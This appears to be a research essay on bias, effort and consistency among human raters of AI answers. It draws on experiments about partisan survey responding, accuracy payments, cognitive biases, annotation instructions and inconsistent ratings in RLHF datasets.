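These early results now look larger than average. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises a 2026 article in which Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, used one method to reanalyse the raw data from 44 American studies with 71,000 participants. Without any treatment, Democrats and Republicans differed by an average of 19% of the scale. Treatments meant to make people answer more sincerely or accurately reduced that gap by about a quarter, to about 14%. The 23 payment treatments did better than most, reducing it by about a third. Requests and pledges to answer honestly or accurately reduced it by only about 2% of the scale.

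Even without treatment, Democrats' and Republicans' average answers to 242 questions were strongly correlated (0.81), and the correlation rose to 0.86 with treatment. Researchers had picked most of these questions because they expected partisan answers, so the parties would probably agree even more on a random set of facts.

Graham found no clear sign that people with the strongest party loyalties change their answers most when paid. They should if people give partisan answers to support their side, because the most loyal would do so most. The treatment removed 17% of the gap among people who only leaned towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones. Nor did more educated people change more, though they should be better at working out which answer helps their party. A company therefore couldn't expect to deal with expressive answers by screening out its most partisan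 raters. But strong partisans started with a larger gap, so removing them would still reduce the overall lean of the ratings.

Larger payments have not clearly worked better than small ones. In the 2012 experiment, 10 cents cut the partisan gap by 56% and $1 cut it by 80%, but that difference was only marginally significant, and 75 cents seemed to do less than 10 cents. The other experiment that varied the amount found no convincing difference either. Three experiments randomly assigned some people to be paid and others to be asked for honest or accurate answers. Payment worked no better than the request in two of them and much better in the third.

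More than a third of the 44 studies used Mechanical Turk, where AI companies have also hired raters, and the effects there were similar to those in higher-quality samples. This is some reason to expect crowdworkers to respond to stakes as other people do. But these workers were answering a short survey, and people who rate answers all day under a time target might respond less to a small bonus, or more if they badly need the money.

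### Two experiments around the 2024 election

Two recent experiments on economic forecasts seem to contradict each other. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, a preliminary working paper, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year, first in September 2024, under a Democratic president, and again in March 2025, after Donald Trump took office. Without payment for accuracy, Republicans and Democrats each forecast higher inflation when the other party held the presidency. Republicans' average forecast fell from 7.3% to −1.6%, while Democrats' rose from 2.1% to 14.9%. Paying for accuracy removed roughly 70% of the difference between the parties.

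In his other experiment, Graham asked people to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet published, and offered some of them $2 for getting the number right (Dolan 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). Among people not offered money, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive about the economy than Democrats. Among those offered money, the difference was 0.38, a 14% drop that could easily be due to chance.

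| | Rholes and Wabitsch | Graham, as reported by Dolan |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2024 and March 2025 | April and May 2025 |
| Participants | About 1,000 in each wave, from Prolific | More than 2,800 recruited, from Prolific |
| Forecast | Inflation over the next year | GDP growth, unemployment and inflation figures about to be published |
| Reward | Up to $10, rising with accuracy and paid a year later | $2 for the correct number |
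| Measure of the gap | Distance between the parties' whole distributions of forecasts | Average difference in standard deviations |
| Effect of the reward | Gap fell by 75% in 2024 and 66% in 2025 | No significant change |

Both teams recruited on Prolific and were in the field within weeks of each other in spring 2025, so the platform and the political situation can't explain the disagreement. But one team's reward rose with accuracy, which gives people a reason to moderate a wild guess even if they have no hope of being exactly right, while the other paid $2 only for the correct number. Much smaller all-or-nothing rewards worked in the 2012 experiment, though, so the difference in payments is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

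How the gap is measured seems to matter more. Rholes and Wabitsch calculated how far the Democrats' forecasts would have to move, on average, to match the Republicans'. A few forecasts of 50% can add a lot to this distance. In March 2025, unpaid Democrats had an average forecast of 14.9% but a median of 5%, so a minority with very high forecasts was pulling the average up. Paying for accuracy changed the medians much less than the averages. The median Democrat went from 5% to 4% and the median Republican from 1.8% to 2%, which narrowed the gap between them by 38%. Graham also sorted each answer into better, the same or worse, which ignores how extreme it is, and on that measure payment didn't reduce the gap at all.

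So the two results may be compatible, because payment could stop people exaggerating without changing their minds about whether the economy was getting better or worse. Some of the extreme inflation forecasts may also have been careless rather than partisan, though carelessness alone wouldn't explain why they came mainly from whichever party was out of power. Chance could also have affected either result. The main comparison in *When Talk Isn't Cheap* had only about 150 Democrats and Republicans in each payment group per wave, and Graham says he cannot rule out a small effect. He also asked people to write down their thoughts before they answered, which might have made even the unpaid ones more careful.

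For an AI company, it would matter whether payment reduces exaggeration or changes people's minds. A rater who scores answers from 1 to 7 can exaggerate, and payment might turn a partisan 1 into a 3. A preference label has only two options, so a rater who became less extreme but still leaned the same way would produce the same label. In Graham's reanalysis, treatments had similar average effects on questions with two options and on those with longer scales, which gives some reason to hope that payment would change preference labels too.

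### When many people decide together

Another way to change the stakes is to change pivotality, the chance that one person's answer decides the outcome. This is closer to the situation of raters, whose labels a company pools with many others.

In *Partisan Bias and Expressive Voting* (2018), the economists Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews compared people who answered factual questions alone with people who voted on the answer in a group. The voters, whose individual votes often didn't determine the result, gave more partisan answers. But when the same researchers later asked about COVID-19, they found no difference between voting and deciding alone.

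COVID was also one of the topics on which Graham's reanalysis found the weakest evidence of expressive answers. People may have already settled on their beliefs about the virus because they had to act on them, by getting vaccinated or staying at home, and so held the same view whether or not an experiment gave them a reason to be accurate. If so, pivotality matters most on questions that people have never had to think through. But the two sets of experiments also took place at different times, so the topic may not be the cause.

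Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni tested a similar idea with moral choices instead of facts in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009). In their theory, as in Lomasky's imagined tax to help the poor, the less likely a vote is to decide the result, the less a voter expects to lose by voting for what is right. The theory predicts that in larger elections, the option voters consider morally better will do better, and people who get little satisfaction from voting ethically will be more likely to stay at home. Their laboratory results were consistent with both the theory and the predicted moral bias.

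In the experiment, lowering the stakes made people less selfish, which many would call an improvement. Low stakes could make raters' feedback better or worse. A rater with nothing at stake might choose the answer that sounds more principled, such as one that declines to help with something slightly improper, even if they would want that help themselves. The label would then record how the rater thinks other people's requests should be answered. Whether that is an error depends on what the company asked for.

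### What does the money change?

Researchers disagree about why payment narrows the partisan gap. Suppose a Democrat says that unemployment has risen under Trump, but gives a different answer when offered 50 cents for the right one. She may have known the truth and misreported it. Or she may have had no figure in mind and relied on the first thing she remembered, a factory closure on the news. The money would then have given her a reason to keep thinking, and she recalled how easily her sister had found a job. This second explanation is congenial inference, in which people sincerely reach a biased answer because considerations that favour their party come to mind first. In Caplan's account, she was already convinced that unemployment had risen, and reconsidered only when being wrong could mean losing the payment.

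The clearest evidence of misreporting comes from questions that require little inference. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowd at Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration and the much larger crowd at Barack Obama's, and asked which had more people. About 15% of Republicans picked the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Some of the 15% may have misunderstood the question, but that doesn't explain why Republicans chose the smaller crowd almost four times as often. Similarly, when Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, many Florida Republicans who usually voted by post, according to official records, told Enrijeta Shino and colleagues that they usually voted in person.

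Few people misreported in the crowd experiment, however. Only 15% of Republicans picked the smaller crowd, even though they could defend their president that way without penalty. In the 2008 survey by Prior and colleagues, congenial inference seems to explain most of the change better than people revealing facts they had been hiding. If people had known the right answers, the appeal for accuracy should have made more of their answers correct. Instead, they made more errors in the other party's favour, as one would expect if they didn't know the answer and were trying to correct for their own bias. The number of correct answers is too uncertain to settle the matter, though.

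Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let people choose which sources to consult before answering, and paid some of them for correct answers. Payment reduced the partisan gap by about a third, but paid and unpaid people chose the same kinds of source. If payment reduced the gap by making people more even-handed, it should probably have changed which sources they chose. The experiment doesn't show whether payment changed how people interpreted what they read.

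Caplan's view is the hardest to test. People who are attached to a belief and confident in it should need more than a few cents to reconsider, so the large effect of 10 cents in 2012 suggests that many of the answers were either insincere or not thought through. Yet some beliefs may give so little pleasure that 10 cents is enough to make people reconsider them. The Graham experiment that Dolan describes is harder to reconcile with Caplan's view. People who were offered $2 spent longer on the questions and were more likely to leave the survey page, apparently to look things up, but their partisan gap and the reasons they wrote down were much the same as in the unpaid group.

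Some beliefs that look like partisan cheerleading seem to be sincere. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested whether people who endorsed Trump's false claim that fraud had decided the 2020 election really believed it. They encouraged people to be honest, let them express related feelings separately, asked in a way that concealed each person's answer, and let people bet on predictions that followed from the claim. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim appeared to believe it, and about half of these believers were confident.

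Malka and Adelman argue in *Expressive Survey Responding* that there is only limited evidence of insincere answers on divisive political matters. They also reject the reassuring idea that people who misreport in surveys will act on the truth elsewhere, since someone loyal enough to say that an election was stolen may also behave as if it was. The 2008 gift-card experiment offers some support for this. Unpaid people gave less accurate answers than paid people, but their answers better predicted whether they planned to vote for Obama. A typical difference in how favourably people described the facts went with a 22-point difference in the probability of planning to vote for him among unpaid people, and a 13-point difference among paid people.

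Graham objects that a measure of belief shouldn't count someone who acts as if an election was stolen but doesn't think it was. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. A company that wants a chatbot to state facts correctly needs the answers people would give with money at stake. A company that wants to predict which chatbot people will choose might learn more from their unpaid answers, which include their partisan feelings.

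### Did people just look the answers up?

Payment could also narrow the gap by making people search for the answer. Someone who had sincerely believed the wrong thing would then get the question right and would seem to have been cheerleading before. If a tenth of the people in each party looked up the answer and reported it, the gap would fall by about a tenth even if nobody became more honest. For searching to explain the typical effect of payment, the money would have to make about a third of people search.

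Paid participants seem unlikely to have done better in the early experiments by looking up answers. In 2008, Bullock and colleagues gave people 20 seconds for each question and included two obscure ones, such as when Bangladesh became independent, that few people could answer without searching. Paid participants did no better on these than unpaid ones. Prior and colleagues also limited the time, and their results hardly changed when they left out people who had taken longest or had fast internet connections. Some people probably still looked up answers despite these precautions.

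Forecasts avoid part of the problem because nobody can look up a number that doesn't exist yet, but people can still look up last month's inflation rate or a professional forecast. In the inflation experiment, paid forecasts were closer to those of professionals. Either more honest answers or better research could explain this.

AI companies would mostly benefit from raters searching for answers. Searching spoils a survey because researchers want to know what people believed beforehand, but a company wants correct labels, so a rater who checks a claim before approving it is doing the job well. Payment experiments may therefore understate how much higher stakes could improve accuracy among raters who have enough time and permission to search.

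A related problem is that people who are paid for "correct" answers may try to guess what the researcher considers correct. Survey researchers can limit this by asking for an official statistic. The problem would affect raters more, because no official statistic can settle whether an answer about abortion is fair.

### Choosing a remedy for raters

If raters knowingly pick the less accurate answer because they like what it says, the company needs to make honesty more attractive, and even asking them to be honest might help. It could also ask raters separately whether they agree with an answer and whether it is accurate, so that they can express disagreement without marking the answer as false. Researchers compare this to asking a diner who had terrible food and excellent service only about the service. The diner may call the service terrible to complain about the food. But only one of the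 five articles in Graham's reanalysis that tested this approach showed consistent evidence that it reduced partisan answers, so a company should test it before relying on it.

To reduce congenial inference, the company could encourage raters to think more by giving them more time and telling them to look for evidence against the answer they prefer. It could also keep party names out of its own instructions, but it can't remove them from users' prompts, where the political cues will usually be.

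Neither remedy will do much about sincere beliefs. Raters who hold them will report them honestly, defend them when asked for reasons, and lose money on checks without understanding why. The company would need to give them better information or recruit a different mix of raters. Suppose 70% of raters support one party and 30% the other, and raters in both groups choose the answer that flatters their own party 60% of the time. The answer that flatters the majority party then gets 54% of the labels. If payment removed a third of the gap between the two groups, that answer would still get 52.7%. Recruiting equal numbers from each party would bring it down to 50% without any payment.

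That would remove the political lean but not the error. If one of the two answers is accurate and the other is false, a 50–50 split trains the reward model to score them equally.

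## Do higher stakes make people more accurate?

In the 2008 survey by Prior and colleagues, payment changed which mistakes people made more than it changed how many they made. Most rating tasks have nothing to do with political parties, so an AI company also needs to know whether higher stakes improve judgement when raters don't favour either answer. Researchers have mostly tested this with puzzles and photographs, and only recently with people who check AI output.

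### A month's income for a right answer

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on questions that commonly lead people to make one of four errors. The errors are ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test (base-rate neglect), letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it (anchoring), looking for cases that fit a rule while overlooking cases that could break it, and giving the first answer that comes to mind.

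Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions about a different error for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income. Students took about as long with the $1.30 bonus as with no bonus. Those offered $130 took 39% longer on average but were hardly more accurate.

| Task | Correct at $1.30 | Change in accuracy at $130 | Extra time at $130 |
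|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +9.9 points | 35% |
| Disease and accident risks, in percentages | 11% | −2.7 points | 47% |
| Disease and accident risks, as counts with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 points | 52% |
| Card puzzle with numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 points | 30% |
| Card puzzle with drinks and ages | 59% | +2.8 points | 28% |

Only the 9.9-point gain was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, which the researchers scored differently, irrelevant numbers pulled estimates about as strongly when $130 was at stake as when $1.30 was.

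In the card puzzle, a friend who sometimes lies says that every card in his deck with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the student has to turn over only those that could help show whether he is lying. The correct choices are the 8, because its other side might be brown, and the brown card, because its other side might have an even number. A common mistake is to choose the 8 and the green card, but the green card can't help, since the friend never said that odd-numbered cards aren't green.

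Someone who has made this mistake and stands to win $130 will probably look at the green card again. They will see that an even number on the back would fit the rule, and feel reassured. Looking harder for cards that fit the rule doesn't lead them to the brown card. To find it, they have to start looking for cards that could break the rule, which the puzzle's instructions don't mention.

In the other version, the student works in a bar and must check that nobody under 18 is drinking alcohol. The cards show a beer, a soda, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old. Most students correctly checked the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, although the logic is the same in both versions. The familiar setting raised the share of correct answers by 40 percentage points, while a hundredfold increase in pay made no measurable difference.

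More effort does help when a simple check exposes the error. The $130 bonus helped, for example, on a question about a bat and a ball that cost 110 shillings together, where the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120. Anyone who does this sum knows they have to think again, and the correct answer, 5, is not hard to find.

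The results rule out gains of more than about 4 points on the more abstract versions of the card and risk questions, but gains as large as 14 to 18 points remain possible on the more familiar versions. The round without a bonus always came first, so only the comparison between $1.30 and $130 was randomized. Also, a student in a laboratory can't spend a week learning probability or ask a statistician, as someone with a lot at stake might in ordinary life.

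Enke and colleagues asked 68 economists and students with training in the field to predict the results. On average, these specialists expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one, which was more than it actually improved.

### Clear rules or a bonus?

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) ran a trial comparing pay with better instructions in a task much closer to AI data work. They hired 307 people through Prolific to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. Some participants got only a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help. Others got full rules, which allowed no steps, accepted a doorstep of up to 2 cm and required a handrail on every ramp. The rest got an incomplete version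 of the rules.

The researchers also offered some people in each group a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 base pay if at least eight out of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. They didn't know which ten would count, so they had reason to take care with every photograph. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) applies the same idea by tying a bonus to hidden test questions.

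| | Accuracy | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| Full rules and bonus | 86.7% | 3.4 |

For every 100 photographs, full rules added 39 seconds of work and almost 11 correct answers. The bonus added 67 seconds and about 2 correct answers, plus its own cost. The trial didn't measure the time it takes to write the rules, but a company writes them only once. Incomplete rules, at 76.8% accuracy, were hardly better than the general standard.

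The bonus was large enough to notice. Improving from 75% to 80% accuracy would raise someone's chance of winning it from 53% to 68%, an increase worth about 46 pence for a task that took less than five minutes on average. Laux and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of the bonus only among people who had the full rules. But the gain in that group was about 2 points, close to the average across all groups, so the trial gives little reason to think a bonus works better when the rules are clear.

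The advantage of full rules is also hard to interpret, because one of the researchers had used those same rules to decide which answers were correct. A person with only the general standard might sensibly judge that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp with no handrail, and be marked wrong. Looking harder at the photograph wouldn't have told them that handrails counted. So the rules probably helped partly by telling people what the researchers wanted. Raters of AI answers are in the same position when a reviewer grades their ratings by criteria they haven't seen.

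Laux and colleagues, who first posted their results in December 2023, argue in *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025) that AI developers have an economic incentive to invest in both pay and instructions. Later experiments have not strengthened the case for accuracy bonuses. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters working without AI assistance were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus also didn't make raters with an AI assistant less likely to rely on it too much.

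In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggested labels in which researchers had planted errors. A bonus for the best 10% had no significant effect, though it may have been too small or seemed out of reach. When people had to understand the labelling rules to spot an error, only 31% of answers were accurate. People who took longer made fewer mistakes overall but wrongly changed more correct labels. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, concludes that the effect of a bonus depends on how difficult the task is and how clear the criteria are.

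### Beliefs that money doesn't shift

People may also get a question wrong because they are committed to the wrong answer. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. That month, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues set up a table outside his Bible study in California and offered his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, in four weeks (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012). They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't claim to know the date.

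The median Adventist would give up $5 now for $7 in four weeks. Of Camping's 23 followers, 22 preferred $5 now to any later sum, even $500, and the other wanted at least $200 to wait. If the followers were otherwise as patient as the Adventists, $500 in four weeks would be worth about $357 to them now. Someone who prefers $5 must therefore think there is less than a 1.4% chance that the world will carry on as normal.

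The study also varied how much money people could expect to lose by acting on the belief. Some people's choices had a 50% chance of counting, and others' had only a 6% chance. If the world didn't end, refusing every later sum meant giving up about $74 on average when the choice counted. The expected loss was therefore about $37 in the 50% group and $4.60 in the 6% group. Followers in the two groups made similar choices.

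Caplan's demand curve for pleasant false beliefs seems to have been vertical between these two prices. His theory of rational irrationality leaves the slope open, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does count against assuming that a modest reward will always be enough to make people more accurate. The experiment was very small, and ethics rules prevented Augenblick and colleagues from testing larger sums. Some of the followers had already made financial decisions based on the prophecy. Anyone who would have given up the belief to save money had probably done so before the researchers arrived, so demand in the wider population might still fall as the price rises.

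People who are completely certain of a belief also don't expect to lose anything by acting on it. Someone who believes the world is about to end will see $500 next month as worthless and lose nothing, in their own view, by refusing it. A rater who is certain of an answer likewise expects to pass any check, however large the reward. Even being proved wrong may not change a believer's mind. When the predicted hour for the end of the world passed, people on an online forum for believers suggested that the event would follow Jerusalem time, and then that they had forgotten about daylight saving.

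Few raters are likely to hold a belief this firmly. The experiments on partisan answers suggest that ordinary political beliefs, or at least the beliefs people report, are easier to shift.

### What can professional training do?

Training may limit the influence of identity even without payment. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, asked 253 American judges, more than 200 lawyers, about 250 law students and 800 members of the public to decide two imaginary court cases. In one case, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, where the law banned "depositing" junk or other debris. Half of the participants read that the defendants were helping migrants cross the border from Mexico, and the other half read that they were building a fence to keep migrants out, a difference that had no bearing on whether the containers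 were debris.

Among members of the public who favoured social hierarchy and self-reliance, 77% ruled against the aid workers but only 41% ruled against the fence builders. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the fence builders. Over both cases, members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find that someone had broken the law when that verdict suited their values. The effect was about 12 points for law students, 2 for lawyers and −5 for judges.

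The estimates for lawyers and judges are close to zero, but their margins of error allow for an effect of up to 16 points among lawyers and 7 among judges. People were also not randomly assigned to law school, so those who become lawyers may already have been less easily swayed. The law students' intermediate result fits the idea that training helps, but it is too uncertain to confirm it. Because the wording of the law was ambiguous, the experiment measured whether people ignored an irrelevant fact, not whether their verdicts were correct.

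The protection didn't extend beyond legal questions. On the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, judges and lawyers divided according to their values, as the public did. General reasoning ability doesn't seem to protect people either. Kahan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the people best at careful, analytical thinking were the most divided on such issues. If a reward makes raters think harder about climate policy, they might therefore just find better arguments for their own side.

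An AI company that hires lawyers to rate legal answers may get less political bias along with the expertise, but it shouldn't expect the same lawyers to be impartial about climate change. The experiment also didn't test whether lawyers are fair when their own profession is involved.

### Missing effort and missing skill

Higher stakes can improve an answer only if they change how people work, such as by making them reread their answer or check a sum. They help when people could have answered well but didn't bother, and help little when the task is beyond people's skill. That skill includes knowing what counts as a right answer, such as whether a ramp needs a handrail.

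The difference greatly affects how much a company would have to pay. In the earlier example, careful reading took an extra 50 cents' worth of effort and the company checked 5% of labels. If careful reading raises the rater's chance of being right from 60% to 90%, the effort is worthwhile once passing a check is worth about $33. If the prompt is so hard that careful reading raises the chance only to 62%, passing would have to be worth $500.

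A company could find out which problem it has by offering an accuracy bonus to a random group of raters, on prompts with known answers, and timing them. If they take longer but do no better, they probably lack skill, and clearer instructions or different raters would help more than money. If they don't take longer, the bonus may have been too small, like the $1.30 in Nairobi.

Spotting an ignored instruction depends mostly on effort. If a user asks for a summary of under 100 words with no bullet points and gets a 140-word bulleted list, any rater who rereads the request and counts the words can see the problem. As with the bat-and-ball problem, a simple check is enough to find the mistake. Higher stakes should help here if the rater has time to check.

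A rater with no mathematical training who has to check a proof is more like a student staring at the green card. They can read every line twice and still not notice that the third step assumes what the proof is supposed to show. A bonus might even lead them to reject a correct proof because one step looks odd. The company needs a mathematician, or a program that can check the proof, and should let other raters skip the task. Effort matters again for the mathematician, because even an expert can miss a bad step by skimming.

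Judging whether an answer is politically balanced takes both effort and skill. Any careful reader can notice that an answer about rent control gives one side three paragraphs and the other a single sentence. Raters can notice that it omits the other side's best argument only if they know that argument, and they are less likely to know it if they and their friends all disagree with it. A bonus could encourage them to read to the end, but someone would have to decide which answer was balanced before the company could pay it, and raters might just guess that person's opinion. More specific rules might help, such as requiring an answer to include each side's main argument in terms its supporters would accept. But whoever writes the rules decides which positions count as sides, just as the researchers in the wheelchair trial decided that a ramp needs a handrail.

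## Do raters of AI answers give careless or empty judgements?

Most of the payment experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could see who was wrong. But most ratings of AI answers have no answer key, so a score of 70 looks the same whether the rater considered the answer carefully, skimmed it or had no view of it.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, many people answered almost at random when interviewers repeated a question months later. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter a non-attitude. Low effort is a different problem, because a low-effort rater could form an opinion by thinking harder. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF may not reflect real preferences, and that some are non-attitudes. Their evidence comes from people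 who rated AI replies or requests to an AI, and it includes no variation in what those people stood to gain or lose.

### One greeting, three scores

Someone with a settled opinion should give roughly the same score when rating the same thing twice. Few datasets contain deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for accidental ones. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people chatted with AI models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI, from 0 to 100.

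Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to score how similar each pair of texts was in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings were 15 or more points apart. 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

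The 36% overstates inconsistency. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by nearly all the participants. In four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one request more harmful than the other. In one such pair, both requests were for stories about children tormenting a cat, but one asked for much more graphic detail. A rater who scores the graphic version 20 points higher is doing the job properly, yet Ghafouri and colleagues count that rater as inconsistent in the 36% and as consistent in a later part of the analysis. About 106 of the 240 pairs of ratings counted as inconsistent are of this kind, and without them the share falls to 20%.

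In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, a figure that seems to come from a much wider search that found about 44,000 pairs. The share of inconsistent pairs in that search stayed close to 55% whether the program required a similarity of 0.6 or 1. If the stricter requirement had selected replies that were more alike, the share should have fallen. The program probably matched only the prompts, and so compared different replies to the same prompt, which PRISM asked people to score differently if one was better.

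### What the 44 repeats can show

The strictest test used cases where the same person had rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
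| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or confusion | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 91 and 50 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the cases, but the researchers picked these cases because the scores conflicted, so the percentage doesn't apply to ratings in general. The 25 are less than 4% of the 683 pairs they started with. The classification also depended heavily on the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about an exchange. They decided that nobody could about greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 conflicts over small talk as non-attitudes. Even if they are right, a rater with no opinion about "Hi there!" may have a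 clear one about medical advice.

Many of the repeats may not have been rated on separate occasions either. After the opening exchange, PRISM showed people two replies from the same model at once. If the model wrote the same reply twice, the rater saw one text with two sliders. Several of the published examples, such as a reply to a user's thanks, clearly come from the middle of a conversation. In four of the nine examples, one of the scores is exactly 50. If the slider started at 50, these raters may have scored one copy and left the other alone, which would be a reasonable way to treat a duplicate.

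Kirk and colleagues had already examined identical replies without selecting those with conflicting scores. In 44 cases where one person scored the same reply more than once, the scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. When different people rated an identical exchange, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Raters usually saw the duplicates together, which makes consistency easy. Still, most could place the slider where they wanted it, so clumsy use of the slider doesn't explain why people differed so much from one another.

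PluriHarms allows a rough estimate of how many raters answered at random. It includes a pair of harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied and what degrees they hold, and 5% of raters gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart. Two random positions on the scale are that far apart about half the time, so roughly 10% of raters could have answered this pair at random. The estimate doesn't count careless raters who leave the slider in much the same place every time.

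On the reactor requests, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. Most of them were probably reacting to the wording, because the request that mentioned "ignoring alarms" scored 15 points higher on average than the one about maximising power output. They may have skimmed for alarming words, or thought the request about power came from an engineer.

### Do inconsistent raters see less harm?

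Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower than the more consistent half. They used a different measure of consistency for this result. They grouped the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variation in a rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made little difference to the scores, and they treated high ratios as a sign of unstable judgement.

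Random answering pulls a person's average towards 50, so it would lower the average of anyone who otherwise saw a lot of harm. But if careful raters averaged 70, about two-thirds of the ratings in the less consistent half would have to be random to explain the 13.2-point gap. The 14 requests in the seven pairs averaged only 55. If they are typical, the more consistent half averaged about 62 and the other half about 49, which is close to the 50 that purely random answers would average. Random answering may therefore contribute to the gap, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

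Some of the "inconsistent" raters may instead have been reading more carefully. To build PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose mostly from the middle of that range. Requests on the same theme are therefore supposed to differ in how harmful they are.

Suppose five requests concern self-harm, starting with one for a helpline and ending with one for a method. A rater who reacts to the topic scores them 80, 85, 80, 90 and 85. A rater who reads each request carefully scores them 5, 20, 40, 70 and 95. The careful reader's scores average 46 rather than 84 and vary far more within the theme. Under Ghafouri and colleagues' measure, the careful reader would probably look less consistent, and dropping such raters would make the verdicts harsher and less accurate. The published results don't show how many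 raters of each kind there were.

*Position* claims that leaving out the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 requests. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, although only the 17 reversals come from leaving out inconsistent raters. Different five-person panels can also easily disagree on borderline requests, so leaving out a random half of the raters might reverse some verdicts too, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

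They consider whether their raters were simply inattentive. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, but they don't give figures for this. Passing a check also shows only that someone was paying attention at that moment, and attention can lapse over 150 ratings.

They also point out that inconsistency depends on the wording and the type of content, which pure inattention wouldn't explain. This argument is better but not conclusive, because people may try less hard when a task seems pointless, such as scoring a greeting from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income and politics hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a company couldn't solve the problem by screening people on those traits.

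### Experts who disagree on principle

Raters can also disagree because they have thought about the question and reached different conclusions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, after a 90-minute session practising and discussing the scales.

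Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. This measure can overstate disagreement, because it is also low when all the answers are about equally good. On average, a psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the average of the three. The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more on answers about suicide than on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

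The raters disagreed most about whether an answer was clear about the limits of what an AI can do. Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 96% of those that Rater A gave a 4. Rater C explained in an interview that an answer could get a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional, and hardly any did. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both rules are reasonable, and more effort wouldn't have made the raters agree. A company that saw only the scores might conclude that Rater C was clicking the same button to finish quickly.

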